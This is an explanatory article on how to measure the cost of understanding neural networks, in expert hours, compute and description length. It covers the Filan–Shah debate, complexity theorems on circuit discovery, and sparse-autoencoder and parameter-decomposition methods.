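# How costly it is to understand an AI model: measuring interpretability in hours, compute and description length

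## What it means to ask how costly a model is to understand

Interpretability research examines the computations inside an AI model to try to explain how it produces its outputs. This work takes computing power and people's time, and the resulting explanation may be short or enormously long. Researchers disagree about which resource to count, how much of it the largest models would require, and whether anyone could supply that much.

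The models discussed here are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the network's parameters. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web that no human can easily decipher. Even a small network is large compared with anything a person might read through. The language model taken apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has only four layers but 67 million parameters.

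Parameters stay the same from one input to the next, while activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A neuron is a single unit that holds one activation. Reading the neurons one by one and writing down what each stands for mostly fails, because neurons respond in patterns that match no human concept. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts in its activations than it has neurons.

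Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they treat as one unit of meaning, such as "this text is in French". They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that together produce one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found circuits by pruning, which meant freezing every node that a task did not require at its average activation. *Circuit Tracing* replaced some parts of an 18-layer language model with more readable components, trained to imitate the originals, and traced the computation through those. The aim of both methods is a mechanistic explanation, which explains behaviour from the model's weights and internal computations and not only from its observed outputs.

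### From opacity to difficulty

Public discussion tends to treat a model as either understood or not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies cannot fully control their models because they do not fully understand them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, by Claude's developers, says that the strategies a model learns arrive "inscrutable to us". Neither statement is wrong, but both would apply equally well to a model that could be explained in a week and to one that could not be explained in a century.

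Philosophers of science met the same difficulty earlier, with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. He called the process essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all, and he put most of computational science in that class. Durán and Formanek later called a process opaque if a person cannot survey every step of the justification. They took the idea of surveying from the debate over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which rests on more than 1,000 configurations that nobody could work through by hand in reasonable time.

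The word "all" makes these definitions a poor basis for comparison. Simulations of a billion steps and of a quadrillion steps both count as opaque, and a simulation counts as opaque to a person whether they have learned nine tenths of its steps or none. Humphreys remarked in a footnote that readers who wanted a notion of partial opacity could construct one. San Pedro develops one in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and argues that the original wording leaves room for degrees because one process can be more opaque than another to the same person, or become less opaque to that person over time.

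Counting the steps a person knows requires agreement on what a step is, though. Claus Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that the same run of a simulation can be described as a single computation (solving certain equations), as many smaller computations, or as vastly more if every addition counts. The share of steps a person knows therefore depends on how the run is divided into steps.

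Beisbart therefore defines opacity in terms of difficulty. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up and applied it for the first time would find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. Difficulty comes in degrees, so one can ask which of two methods is more opaque. Calling a method simply "opaque" means that the difficulty exceeds a standard set by the context. Beisbart notes that the definition at least makes sense of the claim that machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but leaves open whether the claim is true.

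Another reason to move away from counting steps is that knowing every step may not be enough. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she doesn't necessarily grasp that the earlier value was the reason for the later one, or know what would have happened if a particular computation had gone wrong. By the step-counting definitions, nothing is hidden from her, yet she may be unable to explain the result. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters is in nearly the same position. They can read every weight and log every activation, but why the model gave a particular answer remains about as unclear as before.

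Difficulty in this sense includes computing time. A scientist could find out how a forecast depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and rerunning the program, but Beisbart replies that a run that takes a lot of processor time is itself a barrier. The example is a climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A low-resolution version of the model took about four hours of processor time per simulated month. At that rate, testing one changed assumption over the whole period would take about 5,280 hours, or 220 days on one processor.

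This definition lacks a unit. San Pedro asks whether degrees of opacity can be measured at all, and whether any measure would be hopelessly subjective, but doesn't pursue these questions.

### Explanation cost

Explanation cost is the amount of resources needed to answer a specified question about a model, to a specified accuracy, from the model's internal workings. A model has no single explanation cost, because the figure depends on the question, the accuracy required, who is trying to understand the model, the tools and knowledge already available, and whether it measures the work of finding the explanation, stating it or checking it.

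How much work it takes to understand a model depends on the question, because there are many things to know about the same program. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program follows, how its code carries the algorithm out, and what happened when it ran on particular hardware and data. A person can know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. For a language model, "why did it refuse this request?" and "how does it decide what to refuse?" are also different questions, and the second would probably take more work to answer.

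San Pedro's pendulum example involves both accuracy and prior knowledge. The equation for a pendulum's motion contains sin θ, where θ is the angle of swing, and standard methods don't give an exact formula for the solution, so a computer has to calculate it numerically. Someone who knows that sin θ is close to θ for small angles can replace sin θ with θ and get an equation that a plain cosine solves. The replacement is off by about half a percent at 10 degrees and by 57 percent at 90 degrees. The simpler explanation is therefore available only to a person who knows the approximation, and only for a question about small swings or with a very large tolerance for error. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build the tolerance into their definition of a good explanation of a neural network. The user picks a maximum error for each part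 of the model, and the best explanation is the least complex one that stays within those limits.

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine show that which system seems more opaque can depend on who is trying to understand it. Most computer scientists regard a deep neural network as more opaque than a system of explicit rules. Neuroscientists who study human vision take the opposite view, because the network shows how something built a little like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find both equally useless. One can fairly object that the biologist's complaint is about the disease rather than the program, which is a reason to state the question before quoting a cost.

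The remaining jobs are finding, stating and checking an explanation. Gauderis and colleagues describe the field's standard workflow as decomposition (break the model into simpler parts), description (propose what each part does) and validation (test the proposals). These steps match the three jobs only loosely, since decomposition and much of description are both part of finding. The distinction between the jobs matters because different people may do them. For example, a regulator could check an explanation that took a laboratory years to find.

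Researchers measure how costly a model is to understand in hours of skilled work, compute or description length. Hours are the natural unit while people do most of the interpreting. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls interpretability a "difficult and laborious process" that requires careful analysis by a human specialist.

Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers) or, less formally, in hours on a graphics processor (GPU). *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports its compute unusually clearly. Recording a model's activations on a dataset of 24 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read, took about 5 GPU-hours. Working out which inputs activate 1,000 features took about 8 more. A layer in that setup has some 16,000 features, so analyzing a whole layer this way would take roughly 130 GPU-hours. Working out how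 the features affect the model's next word takes about 4 additional GPU-hours for five candidate words and 12 for fifteen. The recording only has to be made once and every later analysis reuses it, so an analysis takes less compute when the recording already exists.

An explanation's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in an agreed code. Gauderis and colleagues split this length into the bits needed to describe the model's parts and their wiring, which depend only on the model, and the bits needed to connect those parts to concepts the interpreter already has, which vary from one interpreter to another. A model that is easy to understand as measured in hours, compute or bits is not necessarily easy by the other two measures.

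### A function of 20 bits

A toy case shows how much finding, stating and checking an explanation can differ in difficulty. Suppose a box takes in 20 bits and returns one. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a complete table of the box's behaviour takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each input. Now suppose the box computes parity, which means it returns 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, and 0 otherwise. That rule replaces the whole table, and writing it in ordinary text encoding takes well under 1,000 bits.

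Parity is unusual in having a short description. There are 2^1,048,576 tables of this size, far more than there are short descriptions, so nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the table itself.

Checking by brute force that the box computes the parity of its 20 input bits takes 1,048,576 runs, because it might be wrong on just one input. At a million runs a second, that takes about a second. With 60 input bits, the sentence describing the box is no longer, but checking it at the same speed takes about 36,500 years. Far fewer runs are enough if the check only needs to catch larger error rates. A box that departs from parity on at least 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 459 random trials, so someone satisfied with that assurance can stop there.

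Opening the box may help as well. Suppose it contains a chain of 19 small gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs 1 exactly when they differ. Then it's enough to test four cases per gate, 76 in total, and confirm the wiring. (The chain also answers a question that the sentence about parity leaves alone. A box that simply stored all 1,048,576 answers would fit the sentence just as well, so anyone who wants to know how the box works, and not merely what it computes, has to look at the gates.)

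The effort needed to find the rule depends on what a person already suspects. Testing whether any single bit predicts the output reveals nothing, because the output is 1 for exactly half the inputs whichever value that bit has. The same is true when any 19 of the bits are fixed. A person who already suspects that the output is the parity of some subset of the bits can identify the subset in 20 runs by switching on one bit at a time, but someone without that idea could fill in the entire table and never see the pattern.

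Nobody has figures this clean for a large language model, and researchers disagree about which part of the cost matters and how it changes. Some expect the cost ratio, which is the cost of explaining a model divided by the cost of training it, to be far above one for large models. Others equate the cost with the length of the explanation. Those who want guarantees focus on the work of checking a proof about the model. A more hopeful view is that explaining a behaviour need not cost more than producing it. Another is that the cost is mainly labour, which automation will reduce. Some researchers think developers can avoid incurring the full cost.

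## The view that understanding a large model costs far more than training it

An early argument that understanding a model costs far more than training it comes from a 2020 exchange between two AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah. Filan's essay *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* proposed that developers should understand a powerful system mechanistically before they release it, well enough to judge whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. Shah replied in the comments and, more briefly, in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. He called this kind of understanding "far too strong a property for us to aim for". He expected it to cost far more than training the network, which would make it hard to get developers to do it.

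Filan's proposal sets a demanding standard. Developers would have to finish the analysis before the system could do any damage, so they couldn't rely on seeing how it behaved in the world. Filan also didn't want them to use a machine learning system for the analysis unless people had already made that system transparent and verified it. This prevents developers from using one untrustworthy model to check another, but it rules out the most obvious way to save labour, at least until they have a verified system.

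### The 50,000-fold estimate

Shah's evidence was a single image classifier, a network that labels photographs, which Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI had studied for several years. Shah thought they were perhaps getting close to a roughly mechanistic understanding of it. He estimated that human effort already made up more than 99 percent of the total cost of training and understanding an image classifier.

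The implications for larger models depend on how the work of understanding them grows with size. Shah reasoned that if a network divides into neat modules, the work might grow in proportion to the network's size, and the cost ratio might stay about the same. He thought faster growth was more likely, because he doubted that people would easily recognise the modules even where they existed. Even with proportional growth, he wrote, a mechanistically understood system would cost 100 times as much as a black box (a system that nobody has looked inside).

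Filan didn't see why proportional growth would lead to a factor of 100. He also suspected that training costs grow faster than the network does, which would push the ratio down as models got larger, and Shah granted that this was plausible. As for the 100, Shah admitted that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere", and said that an estimate based on existing work would be far higher. He then made one. Training a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. People had spent perhaps 10 person-years on understanding one classifier, and a person-year cost about $250,000:

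10 × $250,000 = $2,500,000, and $2,500,000 ÷ $50 = 50,000.

Shah then listed what would lower this number. The $50 excludes the time researchers spend training the classifier. He expected computing to cost more than researchers' time in future systems, if it didn't already, so including that time would at most halve the ratio. Hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning speed, would also lower it by at most a factor of 2. Data collection could be very expensive, and he wasn't sure how to count it, but he suggested dividing by perhaps 10. An unoptimised training run would probably have cost more than $50, but Shah made no allowance for that because anyone spending $100 million on a training run has a strong reason to optimise it first.

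Applying all three allowances in full divides the ratio by 40, to 1,250. Filan's main objection concerned the cost of understanding. Olah's team had to learn what to look for, and whoever explains the next classifier can start from what they learned. Shah had made much the same point in his first comment, but neither of them estimated the saving, which would have to be very large to close the gap. At $250,000 for a 2,000-hour year, an hour of work costs $125. For a $50 classifier, someone would have to explain the whole network in 40 hours to bring the ratio down to 100, and in 24 minutes to bring it down to one.

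The estimate of 50,000 could mislead in either direction. The 10 person-years were a guess, and they hadn't yet produced a complete explanation, so the true cost was higher. But the model cost only $50 to train, and almost any skilled work is expensive compared with that. The same $2.5 million would be only 2.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The ratio would therefore hold for large models only if the work of understanding them grew roughly as fast as the cost of training. If it did, explaining the $100 million model would cost $5 trillion, or 20 million person-years. Even at Shah's invented ratio of 100, it would cost $10 billion and take 40,000 person-years.

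### Reasons to expect worse from larger models

Shah thought the image classifier was an easy case, partly because people already have concepts for much of what such a network detects, such as wheels or fur. A system that outperforms people may use concepts that nobody has yet, which Shah expected would make it much harder to understand. Filan could think of no way around this, and hoped only that people who had worked out a new concept from one system could use it in others.

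Nobody can keep millions of weights in mind, so people would have to explain a large network at several levels, describing each small part, then the groups those parts form, and so on. Programmers call such descriptions abstractions, and say that an abstraction leaks when details it was supposed to hide turn out to matter. Shah also worried that leaks at each level could cause people to miss a danger. He pointed out that bugs are common even in programs that people write without any outside code and presumably understand mechanistically.

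Filan answered that people could change the network to fit the explanation. If they have a description of a module, and all would be well if the module worked that way, they can train the module to match the description more closely. If they retrain the modules independently, the remaining errors should be unrelated, and Filan hoped that such errors would reduce performance rather than cause a catastrophe. Shah replied that if the description ran fast enough, developers could use it in place of the module. But he suspected that abstractions leak because no good leak-free ones exist, so he didn't expect the method to work very well.

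People are also used to looking at images, and Shah expected networks with less familiar inputs to be much harder to understand. Filan thought this was a minor problem, because specialists in most fields know what their data mean, and someone who understands the inputs can work out what the first modules do, then use their outputs to understand the next ones. Shah replied that this was really the problem of superhuman concepts again, because AI overtakes people much sooner in areas where humans have no natural talent, such as DNA, protein folding and drug structures, than in recognising pictures.

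The two also disagreed about whether image recognition was a fair sample, and neither had evidence that could settle it. Shah gave move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 to the surprise of expert players, as an example of better-than-human behaviour that would be harder to explain than a photo label. Filan thought planning was far more likely than image recognition to rest on crisp mathematical algorithms, which would make a planning system easier to explain.

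In the thread, Shah first offered the laptop as an example of a machine that is hard to understand mechanistically even though engineers design it to be understood. Filan replied that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them, since no one person has to understand every part as long as somebody understands each part and somebody understands how the parts combine. Shah agreed and withdrew the example, but the discussion brought out a difference that affects how much work it takes to understand a system. Laptop makers understood each component before they built the next thing out of it. A developer who trains a large network all at once and then tries to explain it is closer to someone studying a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one. Developers could instead train and explain small modules and assemble larger systems from them, but Shah thought they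 would then fall behind competitors who trained everything together. He also suggested a compromise, in which developers train a moderately capable system all at once, work out what its modules do, and reuse them in a more capable one.

Another commenter quoted a blunter prediction by Wei Dai, who guessed that a human-level system trained only for capability would contain so many interacting modules that no team of people could understand it. Filan thought it plausible that developers could steer training towards simpler structures, and that solutions were lacking partly because people had made little effort to find them.

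Filan accepted cost as a fair test of his proposal and agreed that a factor of 100 was probably somewhat too expensive. He also wrote that researchers would mostly have failed if developers could tell whether a system was dangerous only at prohibitive cost. Shah wanted more people to work on mechanistic understanding, because he thought partial success would make other safeguards more effective, including a possible law on transparency. But he doubted whether developers would ever understand a dangerous system well enough, at a price they would pay, to decide against releasing it.

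### Questions that no fast method can always answer

Beyond salaries, Filan's essay raised the more basic worry that some of the information people need about a network may be impossible to extract in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. If so, cheaper labour and faster chips would be of limited help.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this idea to rank types of model. They treated a model M as a function that takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Given M, an input x and a whole number k, their Minimum Change Required query is whether changing at most k features of x can change the model's output. If the model decides on loan applications, the query is whether changing at most k answers on the form could reverse the decision.

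It is easy to check whether changing k features can flip the decision of a perceptron, a model with no hidden layers that adds up weighted features and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. The method is to calculate how far each change would move the total towards the other side of the threshold, make the k most effective changes, and see whether the decision flips. For example, if a perceptron accepts when 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, an applicant with all three features scores 6. Switching off a lowers the score to 3, so one change is enough.

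This shortcut fails for networks with hidden layers, because the effect of changing one feature can depend on which others change with it. Trying every set of exactly 10 features out of 100 would take about 17.3 trillion runs, or 200 days at a million runs a second. There might be a faster method, but Barceló and colleagues proved that the query is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest networks with hidden layers. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed "yes" is quick to check, in this case by running the network on y. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would provide one for every problem in the class. Computer scientists widely assume that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

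The proof links the query to a graph problem called vertex cover, which is to decide whether, in a set of dots joined by lines, you can pick k dots so that every line has at least one end at a dot you picked. A network with hidden layers can imitate any logical circuit, so one can build a network that has an input for each dot and outputs 1 exactly when the dots whose inputs are 1 cover every line. If all the inputs start at 0, the smallest set of inputs that must change to flip the output is the smallest cover. A fast method for answering the query on every network would therefore solve every vertex cover problem quickly too.

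Barceló and colleagues compared multilayer perceptrons with perceptrons and with free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice along a path. Their results for four queries are below, where "P" means that a polynomial-time method exists.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
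| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k features that settles the decision whatever the rest are? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features settle the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

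Problems that are coNP-complete are like NP-complete ones, except that "no" is the answer that is quick to check. Computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, and #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. No query in the table is easier for multilayer perceptrons than for the simpler models, and most are harder if these classes differ. This agrees with the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable than trees or linear models. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the query.

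Checking an explanation can be the hard part, as it was for the parity box. A set of features settles a network's decision only if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. Confirming that a proposed change flips the decision takes only one run of the network.

These questions concern inputs, whereas a mechanistic explanation concerns the network's internals. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied the approach to circuits. One task is to take a multilayer perceptron M, an input x and a limit u, and find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on that input, C(x) = M(x). This is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. They also proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as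 every problem in NP) to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose activations can be overwritten to control the output. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to neuron-by-neuron circuit discovery in language models.

Adolfi and colleagues used parameterized complexity to study whether the circuit queries become manageable when some quantity, such as the number of layers, stays small. Many of them remain hard even when the depth, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. In general, there is also no efficient way to guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Barceló and colleagues found that depth does affect the input query about minimum change. For networks whose weights have few digits, this query is strictly easier with 6 layers than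 with 36, assuming that the levels of a particular hierarchy of complexity classes are all distinct.

The NP-completeness results rule out a fast method only if P and NP differ, which is still unproven. The parameterized results for circuits need a stronger assumption, that the classes FPT and W[1] differ.

### Whether trained networks are the hard cases

These theorems all concern the worst case: given the assumptions, no fast method works on every network, but one might still work on the networks that people actually train. The vertex cover construction, for example, produces a network designed to encode a graph problem. Barceló and colleagues listed the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and did not claim that their measure captures everything people mean by interpretability.

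Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is itself NP-hard in general, even for tiny networks, but developers train enormous ones by settling for weights that are good enough. Worst-case hardness alone therefore can't show that explaining a model takes more work than training it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes the search for mechanistic explanations of network behaviour as "an ambitious bet", and these theorems don't rule out its success.

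Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree about which circuit is responsible for a behaviour, and circuits that match the network on test data can stop matching it on other inputs. These failures are fair evidence that current methods fall short, but weaker evidence that the problem is hard, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

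*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that explanations can become harder to find when they only have to hold for realistic inputs. Its example is a decision tree that sorts images into 0s and 1s. Finding a set of pixels that settles the tree's decision, none of which can be dropped, takes polynomial time if the remaining pixels can have any values. If the explanation should ignore images that show neither digit, recognising those images may require a neural network far more complex than the tree, and the task becomes NP-hard. This leaves open whether trained networks are easier to explain than the worst case.

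Some useful questions about circuits are tractable for every network. Researchers can find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another by running the network on both sets and comparing the activations with a threshold. To check whether a behaviour survives the loss of any neurons from a chosen group, they can try every combination, which takes about a million runs for a group of 20 neurons and a single input. Finding a small circuit for a single input is NP-complete rather than harder, so they can translate it into a logic problem and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice but aren't guaranteed to. The translation isn't available for circuits that must match the network on every input.

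Adolfi and colleagues also propose settling for a quasi-minimal circuit, one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Such a circuit is easy to find. If the neurons are listed in any order and removed from the front, the loss of a single neuron must change the result at some point, because the full network gives the right output and, in the usual case, a network with everything removed doesn't. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a widely used automated method, which deletes components one at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes, succeeds when it does because it solves this easier problem. But since only one neuron has to be essential, the circuit could still contain 900,000 others, most of them unnecessary, and somebody would have to work out what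 they do.

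## The view that the cost is the length of the explanation

A circuit with 900,000 neurons may be quick to find, but a full explanation of it would be long. Some researchers measure how hard a model is to understand by the length of its explanation. They count that length in bits and prefer the shortest explanation.

The idea comes from statistics, where the minimum description length principle is a rule for choosing between theories of the same data. Imagine that a sender has to transmit data D to a receiver, and that the two have agreed on a code in advance. The sender can first transmit a theory M, and then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data. The total length is

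L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M),

and the best theory is the one with the smallest total. Suppose the box that computes the parity of 20 bits gives the wrong answer on 100 of its 1,048,576 inputs. Stating the rule takes fewer than 1,000 bits, and naming each exception takes 20, so the rule and its exceptions together take fewer than 3,000 bits. The full table takes 1,048,576.

Bits have one clear advantage over hours, which is that the count doesn't depend on who did the work. Shah's guess of 10 person-years for the image classifier includes every false start, and a second team might reach the same explanation in a tenth of the time. The explanation would be equally long either way. Its length does depend on the code, though, and on what the receiver already knows. (Two related measures are surprise accounting, which adds the bits of coincidence an explanation uses to those it leaves unexplained,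 and the length of a proof about the model.)

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. For every token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations, but only once. In the usual design the decoder is simply the dictionary, a list with one direction for each feature. For a chosen tolerance ε, they define

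MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), where Loss(x, x̂) < ε.

Here x stands for the activations, x̂ for the friend's reconstruction, and DL(SAE) for the number of bits the sender transmits with a given autoencoder. The minimum description length is the length of the shortest code whose error stays below ε.

For example, suppose a model represents each token with 768 numbers of 8 bits each, and an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,384 features can reproduce those numbers closely enough with 40 active features. Sending the numbers directly takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. Since 16,384 is 2^14, identifying each active feature takes 14 bits, and giving its strength takes 8 more. Sending the features therefore takes 40 × 22 = 880 bits, about a seventh as many.

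This sum leaves out the dictionary, which contains 16,384 × 768 numbers, or about 101 million bits. The autoencoder saves 5,264 bits per token, so it takes about 19,000 tokens to make up for the dictionary. Spread over a million tokens, the dictionary adds about 100 bits to each, and over a billion it adds about 0.1. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore ignore it when the dataset is large.

The sum also leaves out the effort of understanding the features. The friend can rebuild the activations from the 880 bits without knowing what any feature means. If it takes ten minutes to work out what one feature means, the whole dictionary takes about 2,700 hours. The message would still be 880 bits long if nobody did this work, or if the features stood for nothing a person could name.

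A short explanation can still be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. Their example is "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball", which add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader might have to study how the features interact, and 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. An autoencoder that reconstructs activations by adding up one direction per active feature meets the requirement, but nonlinear decoders generally don't, even if they produce a shorter code.

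For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three codes using the approximate upper bound

DL ≲ L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B the bits for each strength and D the size of the dictionary. A published autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000 takes 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. As they acknowledge, this comparison is a little unfair, because the autoencoder recovers only 93 percent of the variation in the activations.

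The third code has a separate dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so exactly one feature is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives about 2,006, with 1,999 for the feature's index and 7 for its strength. The reported figure is 1,999 × 7, so they seem to have multiplied two numbers that the formula adds. With the corrected figure, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

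A code that only has to cover a real dataset can use even fewer than 2,006 bits. A lookup table with one entry for each of a billion recorded activations needs a 30-bit index, and the message is only 37 bits long. By the formula, this table easily beats the autoencoder, although it explains nothing. It loses only when the dictionary is counted, because the table stores a separate 5,376-bit entry for every token. Ignoring the dictionary is reasonable if its size is fixed, but not if it grows with the data.

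### Why fewer active features can mean a longer code

Researchers often use a small number of active features as a proxy for interpretability. By this standard, a wider dictionary is almost always better, because its features can be more specific and fewer have to be active at a time. Taken to the extreme, the dictionary becomes a lookup table with one feature for each input.

Counting bits penalizes wider dictionaries. If the dictionary in the 880-bit example doubles to 32,768 features, each index takes 15 bits instead of 14. If the number of active features then falls from 40 to 39, the code is sparser but longer, at 39 × 23 = 897 bits.

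A wider dictionary also tends to break broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One small model had dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues study a toy case with two on-or-off features, A and B. An autoencoder could learn these two, or it could learn three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both at once. If A and B are each on for 10 percent of tokens, independently, splitting lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19. But it raises the average description length from 0.94 bits to 0.95, even with the most efficient code for each feature. If A and B are still each on for 10 percent of tokens but occur together on 9 percent, splitting cuts the length to 0.60 bits, so a feature for the combination is worth having.

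Their experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths on the images and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. That is encouraging, because most people would describe a digit by its strokes. But the evidence that these features are easier to understand is that they look sensible. Images of digits are also far simpler than the activity of a language model.

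In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the two standards parsimony, the number of things an explanation mentions, and conciseness, its length in bits. Parsimony counts a very complicated thing the same as a very simple one. They think moving from sparsity to bits helped with feature splitting and with choosing a dictionary's width, but they still regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

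### Codes with larger units

An ordinary sparse autoencoder assumes that every feature is a single direction, which suits some concepts badly. For example, InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, and a sparse autoencoder likewise divides the full circle of orientations among many features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks instead. A single block covered every orientation, and the position within the block showed which way the curve was facing.

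They also use a more complete count than the formula for GPT-2. It adds the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the position within each, correct the remaining error down to the tolerance, and send the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over all the tokens that use it. Including the correction lets codes be compared at equal accuracy.

Naming blocks takes far fewer bits than naming individual directions. Listing 40 of 16,384 directions at 14 bits each takes 560 bits, or about 401 with a code that ignores their order. If the same directions form 4,096 blocks of four, naming 10 active blocks takes about 98 bits and still makes 40 directions available. But the directions in a block can only be selected together, so the reconstruction may be worse and the correction longer.

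Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision model. To choose the tolerance, they degraded its activations until it performed worse. It classified images and marked out objects almost as well until they had removed about 20 percent of the variation, but its depth estimates got worse after about 10 percent. The same model therefore needs a longer description for estimating depth than for the other two tasks. At the 20 percent tolerance, blocks gave shorter codes than single directions for every dictionary width and level of sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. Even when they allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used about three.

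This is good evidence that single directions are an inefficient way to describe DINOv3. It is weaker evidence that blocks are easier to understand, because the count includes only the bits needed to state a position in a block's three-dimensional region, not the work of learning what the different positions mean.

### Describing the parameters

A short code for activations describes what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how the weights produce the next activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for a short description of the weights themselves. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account would be perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long.

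Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's whole list of parameters as a sum of components. Training pushes the components towards three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original parameters.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible, measured by how many layers and independent directions it spans.

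Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues would count them as one component. Setting that component to zero should leave the network's output unchanged on inputs that don't use the fact.

They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered them with small errors. It was too computationally demanding for larger models, partly because every component was as big as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three aims but used smaller components, and tested which ones mattered by removing random amounts of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues then extended the approach to their small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

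VPD splits each of the model's 24 main weight matrices into subcomponents. Each subcomponent is two lists of numbers, one for the pattern it reads from the activations and one for the pattern it writes. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, but each of its subcomponents has only 1,536 numbers. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then turns the unimportant ones down by various amounts and penalises any change in the model's output. Some of these amounts are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep down the number of important subcomponents and discourage any one of them from being important too often.

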